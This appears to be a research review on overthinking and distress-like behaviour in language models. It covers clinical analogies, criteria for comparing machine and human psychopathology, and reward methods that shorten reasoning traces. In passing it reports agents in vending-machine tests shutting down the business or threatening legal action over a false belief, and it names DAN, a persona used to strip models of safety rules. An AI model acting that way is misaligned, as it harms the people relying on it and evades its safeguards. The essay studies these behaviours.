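In *The age of neurotic AI is here*, the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak discusses a Gemini transcript that a user posted on Reddit. In reply to a routine biomedical question, the model produced what looked like its hidden reasoning. It made a plan, gave itself instructions, promised to be rigorous and then wrote a very long series of affirmations. Several times it said it was ready to write the answer, then started again. It eventually gave an ordinary reply.

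Pollak suggests, from a clinical perspective, that something like rumination may occur in any system that can examine and describe itself but cannot fix the problems it finds. This fits the robot well, since it could describe its failure to dock in great detail but could not repair the dock. It fits the vending-machine agents less well, because they had an easy remedy available but did not look for it.

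A less dramatic explanation is that the model is continuing a familiar kind of text, and Pollak also considers a version of this. Training rewards assistants for announcing plans and promising care, and each promise then makes further promises more likely, as happens when a model gets stuck repeating a sentence. Human writing also contains many stories about failing businesses and deranged robots, which a model can imitate when its situation resembles them. The robot's monologue, which quoted the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and set its troubles to a tune from *Cats*, reads more like pastiche than a report of fear.

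Repetitive spirals don't require negative content either. Pollak points out that when copies of Claude 4 talked to each other at length, they often drifted into repeating serene spiritual language. A search for a way out of danger does not explain why such conversations keep going.

On its own, though, the idea of a familiar story can explain almost any behaviour, because human writing contains examples of it. It does not predict that Gemma will become distressed where Qwen stays calm, a difference that depends on post-training. Researchers would need a way to predict what a model would do if it were only extrapolating from its training text.

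The two readings are also compatible. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a language model plays the assistant much as an author writes a character, using what it has learned about people. On this view, stories about desperate people that the model learned from can influence the assistant's choices whether or not the model feels anything, so an agent that is only acting out a business failure can still shut down the business.

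Pollak notes that psychiatrists tend to judge distress more by what a person does, including whether they can change course, than by how eloquently they describe it. By that standard, o3-mini, though calm in tone, was worse off than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced pleas to be saved from "existential dread" but later resumed selling snacks.

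## Tests of whether people and machines share a process

A reasoning model that keeps checking a correct answer resembles a person who keeps going back to check that the door is locked. Researchers disagree about what such a resemblance means, and have only recently worked out what evidence could settle it.

### What a resemblance could mean

The most modest view, which Schulz and Dayan proposed in 2020, is that people and machines fail in similar ways because they face similar problems. The causes could still be quite different in each.

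Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues propose using language models as experimental systems for psychiatry. In a study described in TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they gave six models texts written to induce seven states, including worry, stress and sadness. The models rated how strongly they felt each state, and a written mindfulness exercise then lowered the ratings. In an interview with Nautilus, *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg compared the models to laboratory mice. Removing a gene can make a mouse behave a little like someone with borderline personality disorder, and researchers can learn from this without believing that the mouse has the disorder. Wekenborg hopes that developers will one day have to show that new therapies work on language models before trying them on people.

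The evidence so far is limited. One specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* pointed out that each condition had only five runs, and that only one model took the test in which sadness led to more negative sentences. The specialist also thought it unclear whether the models reproduced a state or just played a role well.

Sceptics think the models are extrapolating from text about people. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls this *mechanistic substitution*, meaning that the answer comes from a process other than the one the test is supposed to measure. A model might agree with "I feel anxious in social situations" because such words often occur together, without anything in it evaluating a threat. Lin also warns that many of these answers are unstable. In one study, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case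 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Wekenborg accepts that the models may have recognised the study's design and given the expected answers.

If an overthinking model and a worrier share only a problem, researchers can use theories of worry to decide where to look for a fault in the model, but not how to repair it. If they share a process, a change that helps one might help the other. If the model is imitating text about worriers, the remedy may be changing the text it learns from.

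### Three criteria for a shared process

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Marc-André Schulz and Pauline Scheuber (2026) set out what a study would need to show to support the claim that some experience put a machine into a state that corresponds to a human psychiatric process. They give one criterion for each part of the claim. (This is a different Schulz from the one who wrote with Dayan.)

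The *cause criterion* requires evidence that the experience changed the machine. Researchers can copy a trained model exactly and compare, over many runs, a copy that had the experience with one that did not. They should also record whether the change persists in a new conversation, which would mean it is in the model's parameters (weights) and was not just produced by the text of the old conversation. Psychiatrists make a similar distinction when they check whether a psychosis outlasts the drug that may have caused it.

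The *alternatives criterion* requires researchers to rule out explanations that involve no human process. Similarly, neuropsychologists check that a patient with a low memory score was trying. For a language model, the most important alternative is extrapolation from its training text, and Schulz and Scheuber propose two tests for it.

The first test, a *forecast*, applies when a text induced the state. Researchers show the text to models from other developers and ask them to predict how a person or another model would score after reading it. If the models correctly predict the direction and size of the change, the experiment cannot distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. The second test, a *told copy*, applies when training has put the state into the weights. Researchers show the training examples, or a description of them, to a copy of the model from before that training.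 If the copy changes in the same way as the trained model, reading was enough to produce the change.

Another alternative is a *persona*, a character that the model learned from text and that training has strengthened. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect advice. Afterward, its traces more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona people use to get models to drop their safety rules. A change could also come from general damage to the model, a biased scorer or side effects of the training procedure.

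The way a state is induced affects which alternative explanations remain. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught people to fear a face by shocking them, by letting them watch someone else receive shocks, or by telling them that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the first two groups still reacted, but the group that had only been told about the shocks did not. Likewise, a state that follows from the results of a machine's own actions is better evidence of a shared process than a state that a text has described to it.

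The *correspondence criterion* requires an experiment for which rival theories of the human process predict different results. Schulz and Scheuber's example is learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The theory researchers held for decades is that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory is that passivity is the default response to long shocks, and animals with control learn to suppress it. The theories predicted the same behaviour until researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could end the shocks by turning a wheel. The next day, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control. This fits the second theory, in which that region suppresses the passivity.

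### The GPT-4 anxiety study

Schulz and Scheuber applied the forecast to a 2025 study by Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues. GPT-4 answered a 20-question clinical anxiety questionnaire and scored in the range for no or low anxiety. After reading an account of a trauma such as a car accident or an ambush, it scored in the high range. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the score fell to between those two levels. Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the drop to the exercise.

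Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all answered that the study was unfamiliar. When asked how a person would score after reading the texts, all three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. The experiment therefore does not show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or just gave the answers that such texts make likely.

The forecasts did not match every result, and they were wrong about the scores for individual texts. The original study also found that GPT-4's score fell after it read a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this did not recur when Schulz and Scheuber ran the experiment on newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell further after relaxation than any forecaster had predicted. That fall recurred in repeated runs, so it would be a good place to look for something inside the model that the text does not explain.

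Correctly predicting a model's answers to an anxiety questionnaire does not prove that the model lacks anxiety. People also become anxious in predictable ways after a trauma such as a car crash, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are pretending. But people also show anxiety outside questionnaires, for example when their hearts race or they avoid cars. If the questionnaire is the only evidence about a model, and someone who had read the literature could have predicted the answers, the result adds nothing new.

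Wekenborg's study has a similar difficulty, because the mindfulness text more than halved the ratings of models even when nobody had induced any state in them. Schulz and Scheuber conclude that the result of testing a therapy on a language model is best read as a prediction of how patients will respond, which researchers can check in a trial with people.

### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber also rated 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them.

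| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives (did not apply to one study) | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy, but many recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output. No study of a machine trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to exclude extrapolation. In twelve of the thirteen contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. For example, researchers have described chatbots as addicted after the chatbots kept betting on a losing slot machine. But half of the prompts in that study included a hint that the slot machine might have hidden patterns, which is the belief the researchers wanted to detect.

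Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One compared two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis, and its results matched neither. Another compared theories of depression by counting symptoms afterwards, without first deriving what each theory predicted. The third was Marc-André Schulz's study of learned helplessness. It used pairs of identical models that took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards in each pair depended on what it did. The model with control later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 attempts. The effect is probably real, but its cause is uncertain because the study had no told copy.

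Nine of the studies produced states that extrapolation cannot explain, because the machine had never read any text or because every condition had the same input. In one, a program that learned by trial and error relied too heavily on its earliest experiences and later learned worse than an identical program. Nobody has tested whether these changes match a theory of a human disorder.

The audit has weaknesses. Two language models did the rating, and although they agreed on the main classification of 41 studies, no person has checked their work. The forecast has been tried on only one published result so far. Its central rule could reject true matches, since a model that shared a human process would often behave as the literature predicts.

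### Training a model to make depressed choices

Some researchers try to change a model's behaviour without asking it to play a patient. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models on 1,000 everyday situations, each with four possible responses. One copy learned to pick the depressed responses and another the healthy ones, and each output only the number of its choice. In later tests, the copy trained on depressed choices completed open-ended sentences more negatively, although this training had not included writing sentences. Training on paranoid choices led to a different pattern.

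The healthy copy is a good control for the general effects of training. But the responses described depression, for instance by turning down a party invitation for fear of bringing everyone down. A model that learns to pick such responses may have learned to play a character who talks that way. A told copy given all 1,000 examples would help show whether the training did more than teach the model to play that character.

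Milano and Marocco also summarise an argument that disorders can arise in language models without such training, because the models contain networks of symptoms in which one symptom causes another. Such a network would resemble a human disorder more closely than a questionnaire score does. But a model also has to learn that hopelessness often leads to withdrawal in order to predict text about depressed people, so the same network could be part of a disorder or just a means of predicting that text.

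### Two theories of compulsion

Schulz and Scheuber use compulsion, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences, as an example of how a machine could help to decide between theories. In a 2011 experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but knew less about which reward each response earned. When some rewards became worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy people did.

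One theory is that the patients have weak goal-directed control because they keep a poor record of what their actions lead to. The rival theory is that repetition makes their habits too strong. Evidence against the rival theory comes from Sanne de Wit and colleagues, who tried five times to produce habits in healthy people through very long training and failed each time.

Schulz and Scheuber propose using rewards to train identical copies of an agent, some briefly and some at length, and then making one reward worthless. If weak goal-directed control is responsible, all the copies should keep responding for the worthless reward, and all should be poor at predicting what their responses earn. If excess habit is responsible, only the copies trained at length should keep responding for it, and they should predict accurately what their responses earn.

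A third test is more informative, because text about habits already describes the pattern that the habit theory predicts. Researchers would silence the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. The agent should then stop working for the worthless reward if the habit theory is right, and continue if the other theory is right. But few current models have a separate part that researchers could silence this way. Even a clear result would show only that one mechanism is enough to produce compulsive behaviour in that agent, and researchers would still have to test whether patients have the same fault.

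### Whether people and models find the same problems hard

Researchers can also compare people and models directly, without inducing any state. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give these correlations as 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across seven tasks. The second figure rests on only seven averages, so it is less impressive than it looks.

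Critics have raised three objections. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for trivial sums, so they suggested that trace length may be a learned writing habit. Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may help a model produce the next words without recording the computation behind them. Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly without working in the same way, comparing people and models to a bird and a car.

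De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation needs an explanation whatever the mechanism. They also argued that the length of a trace can reflect how demanding a problem is even if the text doesn't faithfully describe how the model worked on it. Their defence of the finding is reasonable, but in making it they give up any claim that people and models take the same steps.

Hu and Wang found that the correlation hardly varied between low, medium and high effort settings in two models, but this was a weak test because the setting barely changed the length of the traces on arithmetic. Sums that involve carrying give better evidence. People were reliably slower on these when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's traces followed the same pattern. A general tendency to write long traces would not produce that difference.

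Longer questions take longer to read, which could by itself create a correlation between a model's reasoning and people's response times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between the length of a question and people's response times. After the researchers adjusted for question length, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning still tracked people's response times.

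### When they give up

People and models can find the same problems hard but differ in when they stop working on them. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models produced longer traces when they failed. People who failed had often given up early, although some had worked for a long time without success.

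A test of everyday reasoning showed similar signs, but a third test did not. On the third test, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model also tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison cannot show how one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle differ.

Wang suggests that the models may overestimate the benefit of further work, or that training may have rewarded features of long answers for their own sake. Wang proposes testing whether further work helps by randomly assigning models different length limits and measuring how often they succeed at each limit.

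Despite this difference from ordinary people, the models could resemble people who worry or ruminate, because someone who cannot let go of an unsolvable problem also persists where others would give up. But the human data on the puzzles are anonymous, so nobody can check whether the more persistent participants worried more.

Another comparison separates two parts of thinking that response times combine. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues asked people and models to find the odd one out of four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Participants pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, before giving their answer.

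By Bayes' rule, one red result raises the chance that a button is the odd one from 25% to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+3\times0.5}=37.5\%,$$

while one green result lowers it to about 6%. A player can do badly by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results, and the researchers measured each kind of loss separately.

Forty-six people completed 100 games each and found the odd button 61% of the time, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. More reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions, and some did this as well as people or better. It helped much less with choosing which button to press, and the best quarter of the human players remained clearly ahead. Evidence the models had already seen had less influence on where they looked next.

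This is relevant to overthinking because each step of thought is also a choice about where to look. A model could correctly weigh what it has found and still choose useless checks. But the task fixed the number of rounds, so it did not test whether players know when to stop.

### Applying the criteria to overthinking

Most measurements of overthinking test released models without a matched copy that had a different history, so they show that a model overthinks but not why. The letter-counting experiment by Dang and colleagues, in which training on wrong answers lengthened a model's traces, comes closest to meeting the cause criterion. The experiment could easily add a told copy, which is the original model given the wrong answers in its prompt. If this copy checked for just as long as the trained model, the training would have had no effect beyond that of reading the answers.

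Overthinking meets the alternatives criterion more easily than anxiety does, because researchers can measure it without a questionnaire, by counting checks and seeing whether an answer got worse. But each of the main examples still has several possible explanations. The vending-machine agents may have been playing a character from stories about failing businesses. Pruning had caused general damage to the models that could not stop. Distilled models may have copied the style of a teacher's traces without learning how much effort a problem needs. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which this kind of training reduced the correlation with human response times from 0.64 to 0.34.

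Some of the excess may also come from a habit of using certain words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small distilled model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter with little loss of accuracy, and failures from excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%. However, a model that is less likely to write "wait" may also lose its usual way of starting a check, so the result does not show whether the words or the decisions behind them caused the excess.

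The experiments on loops and long traces do not meet the correspondence criterion either. They compare explanations of how models work and were not designed to compare theories of worry or rumination. A model that checks too much could be giving too much weight to the worst outcome, as in Gagne and Dayan's account, or it could have learned that thinking is rewarding, as in Hitchcock's simulation.

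### An experiment on checking

One experiment could distinguish a fault in stopping from the main alternative explanations. A reasoning model solves puzzles and can test its answer with a tool before submitting it. A right answer earns 100 points, and each use of the tool deducts 2. The tool returns only a pass or fail code, so the model's input contains no language about doubt or worry.

Researchers start with three identical copies of the model. The first trains on puzzles where the tool often misses an error until the fourth or fifth attempt, so persistent checking is rewarded. The second gets the same puzzles, checks, and number of rewards, but its rewards do not depend on how long it checked. The third gets no training and only reads a description of the first copy's history.

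All three copies then receive puzzles on which the tool is always right the first time, and the researchers tell them this. After each check, the copies bet points on whether their answer is right. If a copy bets as if it were 99% sure, another check could gain it at most 1 point on average, but each check deducts 2. A copy that keeps checking anyway has a problem with stopping. A copy that bets as if it were only 80% sure has a mistaken belief about the tool, and another check is reasonable given that belief.

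If the first copy checks too much even when its bets indicate near certainty, further tests can narrow down the cause. The copies start each of the first three tests from the same record of five passed checks.

| Test | Fault in stopping | Repetition of text | Learned persona | Side effect of training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first copy with the second | Only the first keeps checking | Both keep checking | Only the first keeps checking | Both keep checking, if training in general is the cause |
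| Replace the record with a single line giving the number of passed checks | First copy keeps checking | First copy stops | First copy keeps checking | First copy keeps checking |
| Suppress the internal activity linked to an over-careful character | First copy keeps checking | First copy keeps checking | First copy stops | First copy keeps checking |
| Set a writing task with nothing to check | Normal text | Normal text | Fussy, hedged text | Longer text, if the rewards favoured length |

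The third test is the least certain, because suppressing a character might also suppress the checking itself. As a safeguard, Schulz and Scheuber suggest repeating the training on a network that has never been trained on language. Such a network has no characters or phrases to draw on, so if it also checks too much, neither is necessary for the fault. If the told copy checks as much as the first copy, a description alone can produce the behaviour, and the experiment cannot distinguish a learned fault from extrapolation.

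A fault that passed all these tests could still be unlike any human one. To compare theories of worry, researchers could then stop rewarding right answers while still penalizing each check. A planner that checks to avoid the worst outcome should stop, because a wrong answer would be no worse than a right one, but a copy for which checking itself has become rewarding should continue. People who worry a lot could play the same game. If they stopped checking under the conditions where that copy continued, they would not share its fault.

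## Training experiments on how long models think

If training taught a model to think for too long, different training should be able to correct it. Researchers have tried many rewards, and several resemble remedies that follow from the formal accounts: penalize thinking by the right amount, credit each step with what it contributes, or let a separate process decide when to stop. Most of the experiments used small open models and problems whose answers a program can check. As with steering, shortening a model's traces does not by itself show why they were long.

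### Charging for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract something from the reward for every token. In the usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model answers the same question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. The score of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

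In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a length penalty on DeepScaleR, a 1.5B-parameter model for mathematics. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 54.5% at the start. Training on correctness alone raised this to 55.0%, while training with a length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. The drop was largest on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 36.7% to 30.3%. Qu and colleagues argue that rewarding success in the fewest tokens can teach a model to commit to an answer too early.

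The length of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to its quality. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model, points out that a short trace can be concise or just a guess, while a long one can be redundant or contain a necessary inference. Setting an exact length target doesn't help, because the model can reach it by repeating itself.

Penalties can also make training collapse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for short correct answers. In three runs, they also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length. The model initially scored 88.8% on MATH-500, using about 5,550 tokens per answer. After 1,200 training steps, those three runs scored between 62% and 66%, using roughly 900 to 1,450 tokens per answer. In one of them, the length term for wrong answers had only a thirtieth of the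 weight of the bonus for correct answers.

They attribute the collapse to the division by $\sigma_r$. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, so in a group of two the shorter answer scores +1 and the longer one −1, however small the penalty. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the collapse itself. One of two runs without any length term for wrong answers also collapsed, ending at 59.6%. The printed formula for the penalized runs also subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires.

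One remedy, ACOER, gives the length bonus only to correct answers, bases it on the model's recent output lengths, and eases the pressure to be brief when accuracy drops. It reduced tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with about the same accuracy. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also applies its length weighting only to correct answers. In a 35B model, this led to much shorter outputs with similar rewards during training.

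### Rewarding the value of thought

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a reward directly on the value of computation. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, a chain of thought $z$ earns

$$R=\log p(y\mid x,z)-\log p(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain and $\gamma$ is the price of a token. The chain earns as much as it improves the model's prospects, minus its cost. Calculating this requires the right answer, which the model will not have in use. Over many questions, though, the model can learn where thinking tends to help.

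Over five rounds, the researchers had two Llama models write four chains for each question, then trained the models on the chains with above-average rewards. The questions covered school science, common sense, primary-school mathematics and logic. The researchers compared this method with STaR, an existing method that keeps any chain that leads to a right answer. With the new reward, the 3B model scored 50.1%, compared with 47.4% for STaR, and used 23% fewer tokens. The 8B model scored 63.5%, compared with 61.9% for STaR, and used 32% fewer tokens.

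The reward was meant to make models think less about easy questions in particular. This worked in the 3B model, whose chains were 50% shorter on questions it could answer without reasoning than on the others, compared with 34% shorter under STaR. In the 8B model the difference was 36% under both methods, so the reward shortened its chains by a similar proportion on both kinds of question.

An invented example shows how this kind of reward can preserve reasoning on hard problems. A model can reason for up to ten blocks. On an easy problem, its chance of being right is 60% with no reasoning, 95% after one block and 96% after two or more. On a hard problem, the chance starts at 2% and rises by 6 percentage points with each block. The flat penalty comes from an experiment in *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The model gets 1 for a right answer, minus the fraction of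 the maximum length used, so each block lowers the reward by 0.1. The value-based reward is the logarithmic gain, also minus 0.1 per block.

| Blocks | Easy: chance right | Easy: flat penalty | Easy: value-based | Hard: chance right | Hard: flat penalty | Hard: value-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 2% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 8% | −0.02 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.76 | 0.27 | 14% | −0.06 | 1.75 |
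| 5 | 96% | 0.46 | −0.03 | 32% | −0.18 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 96% | −0.04 | −0.53 | 62% | −0.38 | 2.43 |

Both rewards favour one block on the easy problem. On the hard problem, the flat penalty favours answering at once, with a 2% chance of being right, while the value-based reward favours all ten blocks. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* states that final accuracy equals starting accuracy plus the gain from each step, so removing any block from the hard problem would lower accuracy by 6 percentage points.

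The penalty per block is the same in both columns, but the logarithm measures proportional gains, and going from 2% to 8% quadruples the chance of being right. A smaller flat penalty of 0.02 per block would do just as well here, since it also favours one block on the easy problem and ten on the hard one. Rewarding a right answer and subtracting a fixed amount per token has the same form as the reward in the formal theory that Callaway and colleagues use, so a flat penalty can be correct if it is the right size.

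The logarithm also has a drawback, because it rewards raising the probability of the right answer from 0.01% to 0.1% as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. This could teach a model to work for a long time on nearly hopeless problems. The penalty per token that De Sabbata and colleagues chose may also have been steep. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, 50 extra tokens are worthwhile under their formula only if they make the right answer about 150 times as likely. They did not test the reward on agents, where it would also have to penalize tool use.

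### Crediting each stage of reasoning

When a whole reasoning trace gets one score, every step in it shares the same reward or penalty. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a Qwen3-8B model and found that 18% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a right answer, while half the steps were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. Scoring the steps separately raised accuracy and reduced looping in the model's self-corrections.

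Qu and colleagues reward progress by dividing a trace into stages, making the model answer after each one, and crediting each stage with the change in the chance of a right answer. DeepScaleR reached 55.9% accuracy with this bonus and 55.0% when rewarded for correctness alone. A distilled Qwen 1.5B rose from 44.9% to 47.1% with the bonus and to 46.0% without it. These gains are small, but on AIME 2024 the distilled model needed only about a fifth of the tokens to match its original accuracy. The credits for all stages add up to the final chance of a right answer minus the starting chance, so the bonus mainly changes which stages get credit, and a check that leaves the chance unchanged gets none.

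In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present SWAP, a method that penalizes a reasoning trace only if it is longer than the typical right answer to the same question. SWAP places most of the penalty on the steps that did least to make the right answer more likely. They compared it on a distilled Qwen 7B with other methods, including L1, which trains a model to keep to a set number of tokens, and AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly.

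| Method | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens | Average of six tests: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.0%, 3,743 | 52.3%, 10,579 | 57.8%, 11,733 |
| L1 (exact length) | 91.9%, 2,186 | 43.5%, 4,026 | 53.7%, 4,855 |
| AdaptThink | 91.8%, 1,825 | 52.9%, 8,600 | 57.4%, 9,776 |
| SWAP | 93.6%, 1,573 | 56.5%, 4,708 | 59.5%, 5,872 |

L1 and SWAP used similar numbers of tokens on AIME 2024, but SWAP was 13 points more accurate, so which text a method removes seems to matter more than how much it removes. As in the invented case, the fixed length did little harm on the easier test but a lot on the harder one. Some of SWAP's advantage could come from extra math practice, since the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same problems for correctness alone.

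*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents DASH, a training method aimed at traces in which a model reaches a right answer and then abandons it. DASH finds the points where the model commits to an answer, rewards the passages that lead to a right answer and penalizes those that lead away from it. The reward shrinks each time the model confirms the same right answer. On four mathematics tests, a 4B model averaged 59.5% with DASH and 58.1% with the same training without it. The traces were almost exactly as long with DASH, but they contained 41% fewer abandoned approaches and 14% less hedging. On AIME 2025, however, adding DASH lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%.

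### Choosing how long to think

AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose whether to think before answering, is the closest counterpart to arbitration between habit and planning. It halved token use on MATH-500 but cut it by only 19% on the harder AIME 2024 problems. However, the model makes this choice before it starts on a problem, when it has little information about how its attempt will go.

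Other methods adjust the length penalty to the difficulty of the question. The penalty in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) applies only above a length budget and grows with the share of attempts that the model already gets right, so long answers to hard problems are penalized less. This assumes that harder problems benefit from more thought, which He and colleagues found to be only partly true when they sampled 64 answers to each question. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. The model got easier questions right and the hardest ones wrong at almost any length.

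The CARE method sorts 16 answers to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. Training then penalizes length on that question if the shorter half is more accurate and rewards it if the longer half is, so the method does not depend on assumptions about difficulty. On four mathematics tests, CARE raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 52.7% to 57.4% and reduced the average length of its answers from 11,078 tokens to 6,907.

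Training on correctness alone had already brought the length down to 7,767 tokens, perhaps because the training cut off every answer at 6,144 tokens. Most of the saving therefore didn't depend on CARE. CARE's comparison also shows only a correlation, since early mistakes can make traces longer.

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and use a separate model to control how the reasoning proceeds. This 4B-parameter controller reads the trace at paragraph breaks and either lets the reasoning continue or prompts the reasoning model to continue more briefly, skip ahead or conclude. Training rewards the controller for right answers and, among those, for shorter ones, while the reasoning model stays unchanged.

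With a distilled Qwen 7B, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and shortened the output by 53%. Without further training, the same controller raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.9 points and halved the length of its output. When Wen and colleagues used a 552B model that hadn't been trained for the role as the controller, accuracy was 7.6 points lower than with their small one, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough for judging when more thought is worthwhile.

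Better meta-control can also lead to more thinking. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which work is worth doing next. With three frontier models on four sets of tests, the agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, but it also used more of its computing budget than direct control did.

### Guidance without retraining

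A model's prompt can include advice on how to think. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning patterns that went with success on each type of problem. On diagnosis problems, successful traces tended to pick out the relevant details and connect them to knowledge of the field before working towards a solution. The most common pattern skipped this stage. The researchers automatically converted the successful patterns into instructions and gave them to 15 models, along with about 50 problems of each type.

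Nine models improved and six got worse. Qwen3-14B gained 22.5% on average, and a distilled Qwen 7B had the largest gain on any type of problem, 66.7% on diagnosis. These percentages are relative, so going from 25 right answers to 40 is a 60% gain. DeepScaleR, one of the smallest models, lost more than half its accuracy. The average change across all models was only about 2%, excluding design problems, on which every model fell to 0%.

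Half the problems were ones the model had previously got wrong, and the baseline seems to be that earlier attempt. A second attempt without guidance would be a fairer comparison, because a model can get some of its earlier failures right by luck.

Kargupta and colleagues also compared models with people thinking aloud. One person used 166 tokens to explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632. On a task about reforming health care, the person used 2,071 tokens and the model 747. Telling the model to think less would have helped only with the chessboard problem.

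### Matching treatments to faults

Penalizing tokens suits a model that treats extra thinking as having almost no downside, which rewarding only correctness encourages. If training has made length itself rewarding, as *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* suggests it might, the remedy is to remove that reward. He et al. did the opposite, rewarding Qwen3 models for length. The models' traces became longer, but also more repetitive later in training. Hitchcock's simulated learner became repetitive in a similar way when thoughts themselves earned rewards. But He et al.'s result doesn't favour Hitchcock's account over others, because repetition is also the easiest way to make a trace longer.

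No penalty on thinking length can fix a model that fails to lower its estimate of error after a successful check. DASH and progress rewards suit this problem better because they give little or no reward for repeated confirmation, but these experiments did not measure whether the model's estimate of error fell. A more direct treatment would train a model to state its chance of error after each check and score that estimate against whether it was wrong. This has not been tested as a remedy for loops.

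Another approach is to raise the model's confidence. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes a method that inserts confident phrases into the reasoning trace. This could help a model that doubts sound reasoning, but it could also lead the model to dismiss justified doubts.

Biased simulation needs yet another treatment. Claude Haiku, which believed its supplier had cheated it, needed to compare its prediction with what happened. A length penalty would not have corrected that belief, and might only have led it to make its legal threats sooner. There is some evidence that information about real outcomes helps, since examples with real grades largely corrected Claude Opus 4's reliance on irrelevant details about students. Training agents to predict the result of a setback and then observe it is untested as a treatment for catastrophizing.

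### Clinical treatments and their machine counterparts

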